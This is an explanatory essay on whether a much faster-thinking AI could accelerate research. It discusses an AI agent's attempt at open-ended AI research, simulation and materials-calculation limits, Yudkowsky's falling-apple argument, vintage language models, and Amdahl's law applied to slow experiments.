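In AI research, a program can easily measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but no program can reliably judge whether a paper answers an interesting question well.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on this second kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar data. They gave an AI agent each paper's question without its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate computing time for experiments. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

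The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did the engineering very well. It ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. The researchers only had to supply passwords and the like and repair a bug in the software that ran the agent. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

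The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agent started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. In one case, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and concluded that none could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". It spent less than half of its $3,000 both times.

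The agent also had AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed the most serious ones in with many minor complaints.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably judged research might serve as a verifier for reinforcement learning, which could let agents improve quickly. They can't tell whether their own reviewers were good enough, because both papers the reviewers judged were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

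Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, but more capable models have appeared since. It is also uncertain whether the agent failed because it had no verifier, since both of its papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked.

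The fast-learning child would face a similar difficulty in research. It could check its calculations in seconds but might have to wait months to learn whether other researchers considered its ideas useful.

### Robots trained in simulation

A learner can also practise some physical skills on a computer. A simulator repeatedly calculates how a robot and the objects around it will move over the next few milliseconds. Developers can run thousands of simulated robots at once and reward those that walk forward without falling. At ten times normal speed, 4,000 simulated robots accumulate 10,000 hours of practice in 15 minutes.

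In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated human-shaped robots to walk in about 15 minutes, using a single graphics card. The skill then worked on real robots.

Many skills learned in simulation work less well on a real robot. The simulated floor may be slightly too slippery, or the real robot's motors may respond late and its parts may bend in ways the simulator leaves out. Reinforcement learning makes these errors more serious because it strengthens any movement that scores well, including one that works only because of a simulator error. For example, if simulated feet can sink slightly into the floor, a robot may learn to push itself along by doing so.

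Developers often try to prevent this through domain randomisation, which means varying the friction, weights and delays during training so that the robot must learn movements that work under many slightly different conditions. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out the turns, and the hand made them. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% when it needed 26. If every turn was equally risky, the hand completed about 97% of turns on the easier cubes and 94% on the harder ones. Even a small chance of dropping the cube on each turn makes a long task likely to fail.

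Developers can also measure how the real robot differs from the simulated one. *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a human-shaped robot attempting athletic movements it had learned in simulation, used the recordings to correct the simulator, and trained the robot further in the corrected version. The robot then followed the intended movements more accurately, but collecting the recordings overheated motors and damaged two robots.

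Training in simulation has worked well for racing drones. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone mostly in simulation and used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulation's errors (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

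A drone's flight on a known course is relatively easy to simulate because the drone touches nothing if all goes well. Folding a wet towel is harder to simulate because the robot touches the towel in many places at once, and the towel stretches, sticks and drips. If the simulated towel doesn't behave like a real one, a million attempts will mostly make the robot better at folding the simulated towel.

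### Why materials are difficult to simulate

A learner who wants to make a better battery could try to avoid slow experiments by calculating how each material will behave. The laws needed are well known, and anyone can look them up. For most materials, the main one is the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave but is hard to solve.

The simplest way to represent the electrons exactly is to divide space into a grid and store a number for every possible arrangement of them. With *K* grid points in each of three directions and *N* electrons, this requires

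K^(3N)

numbers. With ten points in each direction, one electron needs a thousand numbers and two need a million. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. They would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle just one more electron, so faster thinking is very little help with this method.

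Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), calculates only how densely electrons fill each part of space, which takes far fewer numbers. But nobody knows the exact formula for how the electrons affect each other in this theory, so physicists estimate it. One simple version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each small region as if it belonged to a uniform cloud of electrons. A method called GW represents the interactions more accurately but takes longer.

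The next table shows how quickly computing time grows. It assumes that a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW. It also assumes that the time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for LDA and with the fourth power for GW. Some newer versions of both methods scale better.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
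| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The extra time does improve accuracy. Researchers often test these methods on the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. LDA often gives less than half the true band gap. In 2006, van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev published much closer results from a particularly careful version of GW. Those results were still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. An 8% difference in band gap is enough to change an LED's colour from green to yellow.

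### Whether learned approximations are good enough

People often reply that a very capable AI wouldn't need exact solutions, because it could learn better approximations. Engineers design aircraft without calculating the path of every air molecule. AI can already predict the structures of many proteins, although it learned this from the results of decades of experiments.

Chemistry provides good evidence for this reply. In 2025, Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a version of DFT in which a neural network supplies the unknown part of the formula. Skala predicted the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists generally consider accurate enough to be useful. It was also about as fast as simpler versions of DFT, and it did not require an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for every new molecule.

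Skala, however, learned from calculations that take much more computing power and are practical only for small molecules. To develop a similar approximation for a complicated battery material, an AI would need accurate examples, which might require enormous calculations or real measurements. A model trained on ordinary DFT results can reproduce them much faster, but it will generally reproduce their errors too.

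Learned approximations can also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, tested three models that predict the forces between atoms. All three tended to underestimate those forces when atoms were far from their resting positions. This affected predictions of how easily ions move through a solid, which battery designers need to know. The errors were so regular that a very small amount of extra training data could correct much of the problem once someone had noticed it.

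Even a perfect calculation might describe the wrong material. A real piece of silicon contains impurities and defects, and a battery electrode may have cracks or traces of water. The learner can't calculate the effect of an impurity without knowing that it is there.

Simulation can still save a lot of laboratory time, because a rough calculation is often enough to rule out bad candidates. Suppose the learner has 10,000 possible battery materials. A quick calculation might eliminate 9,000, and a slower, more accurate one might narrow the rest to 100. Errors in the calculations would eliminate some good materials, but the learner would have 100 cells to build instead of 10,000. It would then have to charge and discharge those cells until they wore out.

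## What can be deduced from evidence already collected

Before building those hundred battery cells, a fast learner could look for the answer in tests others have already done. Laboratories have published measurements of thousands of cells, and few battery researchers have time to read more than a fraction. People disagree about how much more a very capable mind could learn from the same records. Mathematicians can settle many questions by thought alone, but nobody can work out whether an additive makes a battery last longer unless someone has observed something relevant.

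### The message in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One day, stars begin to become either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, one star each second. People read the sequence as a message of ones and zeros. It stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

The message is a picture of another universe, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From the first three, physicists on Earth work out much of how objects move there, even though it has five spatial dimensions. The senders are slow and not very bright, and Earth seems to be a simulation on one of their computers. The people of Earth learn the senders' psychology, get access to their internet and start building machines in their world, all within three days of the senders' time. The people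 of Earth stand for an AI, and the senders for its human makers.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. In the same story, he claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. Three frames are needed to work out the apple's acceleration, since two give only its speed.

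The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would work. It also gives new observations a bigger role than its moral suggests. After ten years of thinking, a planet of geniuses still can't decide whether the first picture shows objects in five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take two minutes to arrive, fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. After the third picture, the physicists have to make a major change to their equations.

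### How much one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it. One bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

If the answer is yes with probability *p*, a yes eliminates the other 1 − *p*, and a no eliminates *p*. The average amount eliminated is therefore

2p(1 − p)

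which is never more than one half, and reaches one half only when yes and no are equally likely. Someone choosing among a million equally likely hypotheses could ask whether number 417,203 is the right one. A yes would settle the matter immediately, but the chance of a yes is one in a million, and a no would eliminate only one hypothesis. It is better to ask whether the right one is in the first 500,000. About 20 questions of this kind are enough, because log₂(1,000,000) is 19.9.

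This limit doesn't refute the claim about the apple. An uncompressed webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 22 million bits. If every bit were as informative as possible, three frames would be far more than enough to pick out the right laws of physics.

However, most of those bits give the viewer very little information. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and the second frame mostly repeats the first. Yudkowsky notes that a repetitive message can't convey more than a compressed version of it, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The exact shade of the apple's skin may help someone judge whether it is ripe, but not measure how gravity weakens with distance.

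The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what ideal learning from data would look like. Solomonoff induction starts with every possible computer program and treats each one as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program that is *n* bits long gets a starting weight of

2^(−n)

so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, and the remaining programs vote on what comes next according to their weights.

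Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever fits them, and so does one that prints 01010101 and then only ones. If the second program's extra instructions take ten more bits, its weight is about a thousand times smaller, so the method assigns a high probability to the next bit being 0.

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs never finish running and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Even a search limited to programs 300 bits long, about the length of forty characters of text, would involve 2³⁰⁰ programs, far too many for any computer to try. A real mind has to guess which hypotheses to consider. Yudkowsky uses the method only to show how high the theoretical limit is. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to making efficient use of what it senses.

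### What a falling apple doesn't show

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, wrote a detailed reply to the claim about the apple. It takes the claim to mean that the superintelligence would consider the theory reasonably likely, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations without having deduced anything.

titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge, some marks disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other. This is enough to guess that the picture shows a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly. Once twenty frames have shown the apple accelerating steadily, the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

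Watching two apples fall might even seem to contradict Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, since the apples don't appear to approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. With no other forces acting, each would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives an even smaller distance, apparently from forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass, but the conclusion is the same.)

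Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, so someone filming fruit would not make such a measurement by accident.

The apple's fall also has simpler explanations than the attraction of a huge planet outside the picture. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in a rocket that is speeding up. Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that someone in a closed room can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. So titotal's rocket explanation is a step towards the theory, which suggests that a clever mind could think of it without much evidence from the apple.

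One good reply from Yudkowsky's defenders is that general relativity isn't especially complicated. Its central equation fits on one line, though each symbol stands for several numbers and relies on the geometry of curved space. The theory is much harder to calculate with than Newton's, but Solomonoff induction penalises long programs, not slow ones. Physicists who accept general relativity still use Newton's equations for falling apples because they are easier.

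But to get from an equation for gravity to the colours of pixels, the superintelligence would also have to describe the camera, the light and the apple, and that description would be much longer than any theory of gravity. Three pictures also don't provide the reasons Einstein had to find his theory natural. He knew the laws of electricity and magnetism and had good evidence that the speed of light is the same for everyone.

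Another reply is that the picture contains much more than the apple's movement. Shadows reveal where the light comes from, and colours depend on how light and matter interact, which might offer another route to relativity. But a webcam reduces all visible light to three numbers per pixel, whereas physicists learned much of what they know about atoms from instruments that spread light into hundreds of separate colours.

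A subtler reply is that the apple's existence is itself evidence. A real apple requires chemistry, chemistry requires quantum mechanics, and somebody must have made the camera. titotal answers by revealing that the essay's two pictures, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A superintelligence might then reason about the world in which the software was written, but it couldn't assume that gravity there resembled gravity in the picture.

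If Yudkowsky means only that general relativity would be somewhere on the superintelligence's list of theories, he may well be right. But a mind that works through every fairly simple theory would have listed it before seeing the first frame, so the footage of the apple would add almost nothing.

### When two theories predict the same data

An observation can favour one theory over another only if the theories give it different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

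odds after = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The odds compare the probabilities of theories A and B, and the fraction compares how strongly each theory predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A superintelligence that started with odds of 1 to 99 for general relativity over Newton's theory would still have those odds after a million such observations, however long it thought about them.

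At the surface of the Earth, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's theory are of the order of

GM/(rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, r the distance to its centre and c the speed of light. That is about 7 parts in 10 billion. For an apple that falls one metre, it corresponds to less than a nanometre. If each pixel of the webcam covers a millimetre, the difference is more than a million times too small to see.

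Three frames give far less precision than this. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 11 millimetres, or 11 pixels, further in the second interval than in the first. If the superintelligence misjudges each position by up to half a pixel, its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong by almost a fifth. It also wouldn't know what distance a pixel represented or how much time passed between frames unless somebody told it.

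A learner with internet access has much better evidence. Clocks on navigation satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, almost exactly as Einstein's theories predict. The learner can read those measurements because other people built the clocks and launched the satellites.

A battery cell that has lost a fifth of its capacity may have used up some of its lithium in unwanted reactions, or part of an electrode may have stopped working. If a paper reports only the capacity, a learner may be unable to tell which happened, however long it thinks. But it could work out that the two kinds of damage should affect the cell's voltage differently during a slow charge, and then search for a laboratory that had published the voltages as well.

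### Having a hypothesis and knowing that it is true

Einstein supports Yudkowsky's point better than the apple does. When he completed general relativity in 1915, the evidence he needed was already in print. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The modern figure for the difference is about 43 arcseconds a century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's theory explained the difference without any new observations. He took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration to the finished theory, and someone who thought a thousand times faster might have needed only days.

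However, a good deduction may still be wrong, as happened to Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who reported Mercury's odd behaviour. In 1846, he used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of his prediction. He later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing unseen matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers spent decades looking for the planet, which they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist.

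Le Verrier was equally clever when he predicted Neptune and when he predicted Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. Both explanations fitted the data, and only observation could show which was true. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believe that thought can replace many tests. Neptune shows how far thought can go, but nobody could have been sure the planet existed until astronomers in Berlin saw it.

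Einstein made a similar mistake. In 1911, he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight passing near it and got about half the value he predicted in 1915. An expedition set out to measure the bending during the eclipse of 1914, but the First World War prevented the measurement. British astronomers' measurements in 1919 favoured the later figure.

Physicists have also correctly predicted new particles by requiring their theories to be consistent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper about automated scientific discovery, examines eight cases in which physicists introduced new concepts into the Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces. It finds that four began with a theoretical argument and no new measurement. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark so that unwanted effects would cancel out, and experimenters found it a few years later.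 They found the Higgs boson almost half a century after it was proposed.

But people remember these examples partly because they succeeded. In 1974, two physicists proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four fundamental forces and implied that protons should very occasionally decay. Detectors built to observe this decay recorded none, and by the mid-1980s their results had ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

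Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, describe the same difficulty for language models. They consider claims that a model's training data make plausible but don't settle. If a fraction γ (gamma) of the claims a model makes in this area are true, then

discoveries / falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

If half of a model's new claims are true, it produces one falsehood for each discovery, and if only one in twenty is true, it produces nineteen. A model can improve this ratio by making safer claims, but its discoveries will then usually be less ambitious.

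They also tested which training data lead to more discoveries. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties, and changes to DNA with particular effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that had appeared after the model's training data ended. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. The explanation is that seeing many facts only once suggests there are many more to find, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed plenty of others. A model trained on such data puts more probability on things it hasn't seen, some of which are true.

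The formula describes what a model proposes, before anyone checks it. Nineteen false proposals for each discovery would be a minor nuisance if checking were fast, but if each check meant spending three months wearing out a battery, testing the false ones would take up most of the laboratory's time.

### Discoveries hidden in published papers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that published papers can together imply a discovery that nobody has made. He had been reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes small blood vessels in the fingers close up, so they turn white and hurt. Some papers reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, were unusually sticky. Papers by diet researchers reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups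 rarely cited each other.

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A trial with 32 patients, published in 1989, found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for those with primary Raynaud's, which has no known cause. It didn't help those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease. Swanson found a good idea by reading, but it took a trial to show which patients it applied to.

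A very fast reader should be extremely good at comparing medical topics. Among 10,000 topics there are about 50 million pairs, and a specialist who knows five topics well can compare only ten of them. However, many pairs will look promising and lead nowhere. If just one pair in a thousand seemed worth testing, the reader would need 50,000 clinical trials and have no obvious way to pay for them.

Old measurements can also lead to new discoveries. In 2017, Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg used a neural network to search data that the Kepler space telescope had collected years earlier. They found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90. Earlier searches had missed it because its signal was too weak.

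In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, seemed to repeat Swanson's achievement. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but hadn't yet published the answer. The system suggested the same answer in two days. *New Scientist* later reported that the researchers had given it one of their earlier papers, which already contained a key part of the idea. Penadés said that everything had already been published in separate pieces and the system had put them together. Combining them is still useful, but it's hard to tell how large a step the system took by itself.

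### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can't fairly test whether a modern language model could make a past discovery, because its training data includes the answer. One solution is a vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

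In 2026, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then asked it about the experiments that led physicists to relativity and quantum mechanics. With heavy hints, the model sometimes produced statements that resembled the right ideas, such as that light comes in definite amounts of energy. Hla doubted that it was really reasoning, because it was so small.

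The hints in the prompt are a serious problem. Physicists in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results and didn't know which ones mattered, but a person writing a prompt today does know and can leave out the distractions. Hindsight helps the model again if it gives many different answers and somebody picks the most impressive one.

talkie is larger, with 13 billion weights, and its researchers gave it a different kind of test. Nobody had written a program for a modern computer before 1931, so they showed the model a few examples in the programming language Python and asked it to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. The model solved only a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet.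 It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

This suggests that the model had some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, although changing one character is a very small programming achievement. Vintage models improved slowly on the test as they got larger, but they remained far behind models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another vintage model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. They compared several vintage models on multiple-choice science questions from American schools, where guessing would get about 25% right, but they didn't test whether TypewriterLM could make discoveries.

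| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of these questions concern things nobody knew in 1900, so the comparison is a little unfair to the older models. Even so, Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. Its failure to rediscover relativity by itself is therefore almost no evidence about whether a more capable mind could do it from the same books. A ten-year-old who had read them would probably fail too.

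Success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can easily get into the training data. A library may misdate a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. talkie's training data should stop at 1930, but the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations. One sentence about curved space in a misdated encyclopedia could ruin a test of whether a model can discover general relativity.

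Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also let in later ideas. Modern Claude models judged talkie's answers and talked to it during this training, and an earlier version ended up answering in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their training answers almost entirely from words in the old documents, though a modern AI still wrote some of the questions.

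Larger vintage models would provide a better test. In April 2026, talkie's researchers said they were training one about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which might be enough to match the original ChatGPT. That is still a small fraction of the text used to train the strongest modern models, and the supply of old text is fixed. A fair test of the strongest kind of AI may therefore need a training method that lets a model learn much more from each word.

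### Discoveries in disguise

Disguising the question is another way to stop a model from answering from memory. *Null Controls* describes a small test of this kind on an open 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI. Each trial gave the model two rival explanations, and it had to identify the reinterpretation, meaning the one that made the same predictions with fewer assumptions. Einstein's 1905 theory, for example, removed the aether, an invisible substance that the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had kept in his.

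The test used three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, with 12 trials for each. Some trials gave the model the real names of everything involved, and others replaced those names with neutral labels.

| Episode | With names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or dust between galaxies | 67% | 42% |
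| The two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still recognised relativity in disguise, apparently because the formula contains 1/√(1 − v²), which has the same form even when the variables are renamed. Without relativity, it would have got only about 35% of the disguised trials right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Null Controls* concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling these episodes instead of judging them. Recall is probably part of the explanation, but the model also did much better on the invented episodes when it could see the names, and it can't have read about those. Meaningful names may make an argument easier to follow. People would also find a detective story harder to follow if it used codes like X7 for the people and objects in it.

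With so few episodes, one unusual case can change the result a lot. The model was also much weaker than the best AI systems of late 2026, which can prove new theorems whose proofs they can't have read. The test would be more informative with dozens of episodes and a stronger model. For now, the result is a good reason to be suspicious when a model explains a famous discovery well, because the model may do much worse on a problem that nobody has solved or named.

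### Chaos, noise and the limits of prediction

Even a learner that knew the right laws and had read every measurement couldn't predict everything, because small errors grow very quickly in a chaotic system. On a billiard table where each collision multiplied any error in a ball's position by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would grow to a centimetre after four collisions. Knowing the position to within the width of an atom, which is ten thousand times more precise, would let the learner follow the ball for only four more collisions.

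The same arithmetic applies to weather. If errors double every τ (tau) days, a forecast stays useful for about

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

days, where ε is the error in today's measurements and Δ is the largest error that anyone can tolerate. With a doubling time of a day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate add five days to the forecast. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, also estimated a gain of up to five days, using detailed simulations. Thunderstorms and other small features become unpredictable much sooner.

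Thinking faster does not reduce ε, but a learner may still make better use of the measurements it has. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, an AI model trained on 39 years of weather records. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. Meteorologists had been working on those records for decades, and there was still more to learn from them.

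Noise is a different kind of limit, because it can affect even simple systems. Physicists know very accurately how long half of a large number of radioactive atoms will take to decay, but they can't predict when any particular atom will. Likewise, a battery maker may know that about two cells in a thousand will fail within a year, but not which ones. The cause may be an unseen speck of metal, and a learner can't deduce its position from the failure rate.

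Predicting what people will do is harder to analyse because nobody has equations for it. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still do substantially better than humans. He draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament. They tended to consider questions from several points of view and make frequent, small changes to their estimates as news came in. An AI could do this for thousands of questions at once without getting tired. But Tetlock also found that experts' political forecasts became little better than chance about five years ahead.

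A learner doesn't always need to predict that far ahead. Someone steering a boat can't predict every wave, but they can correct the course after each one. This works well if the boat responds in seconds, but a learner correcting its idea for a better battery would have to wait for the cells to be built and tested.

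## How far physical experiments hold back a fast thinker

A learner that wants to know how a battery changes over 90 days of use may have to wait 90 days, even if its own work takes only a minute. Kevin Kelly believes that most of science is like this. In his 2008 Technium post *Thinkism*, he uses the title word for the mistaken belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone.

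Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading the entire scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Somebody has to run experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years. Simulated cells can run faster than real ones, but someone has to check them against real cells. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is slightly overstated, since old measurements can contain undiscovered facts, as the Kepler telescope's did.

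Kelly accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science, but he doesn't say by how much. His argument is consistent with either a twofold or a fiftyfold speedup, which would lead to very different worlds.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part took. The same rule applies to research:

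S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the project's time spent thinking, *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which thinking takes 40%. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, then

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.0004) ≈ 1.67

If a project takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the thinking to about a day and a half, but the experiments still take six years. Thinking infinitely fast would save only another day and a half.

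| Share of the project spent thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this principle. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast.

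However, they argue that better thinking also reduces the need for experiments. If it divides the time spent on experiments by *k*, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

If *k* is 5, the ten-year project takes a little over 14 months. Kelly therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about how large *k* can be, which probably varies a lot between experiments.

### How thinking can shorten an experiment

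Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to spend less time waiting for experiments. Researchers may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. They may run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. They may also build better instruments, or design a device that will work whichever of their guesses is correct.

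Battery researchers have sped up slow experiments by predicting results early and using the predictions to choose the next tests. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to charge a cell to 80% in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. They had 224 charging schedules to choose from, and testing them all until the cells failed would have taken more than 500 days. Their program instead predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 charges, used the predictions to decide which schedules to test next, and found good ones in 16 days.

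The experiment was about thirty times faster, but the program could make these predictions only because researchers had already worn out dozens of similar cells. A battery made of different materials might fail in a way that doesn't show up in its first 100 charges.

Heat can also speed up a test. If the reaction that damages a cell has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, a fairly typical value, warming the cell from 25 to 55°C makes the reaction about six times as fast. Ten years of damage then takes about 19 months. More heat would save more time, but eventually the cell would start to fail in ways it never would in a car.

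*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what others would need a thousand to discover. It also points out that people often take a very long time to use what they already have, because nobody has had the idea. The ancient Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783.

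Its other historical example is the Second World War, when, by its estimate, innovation was three or four times faster than before. This is weaker evidence because governments also spent far more on research, and some of the inventions it lists, including radar and the jet engine, already existed when the war began.

### The Human Genome Project and the 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people speeding up slow work. The project set out in 1990 to read human DNA. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

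The Human Genome Project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, but researchers did most of the sequencing very quickly. They reached their first billion letters of DNA in November 1999 and their second billion about four months later. They had better methods, more machines and a private competitor to beat.

The Human Genome Project is good evidence that researchers can remove a bottleneck when the work is easy to divide. A laboratory can cut DNA into pieces and read thousands of them at once, since reading one piece doesn't depend on having read another. The project also left about 8% of the genome unread, largely because the available machines couldn't put its repeated sequences in order. Researchers finished it in 2022, using instruments that could read much longer pieces. A cleverer researcher might have invented those instruments sooner, but would still have had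 to build them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is general relativity. They say physicists took eight years to test it on new data, by measuring starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue the wait didn't hold up any real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could tell it was correct.

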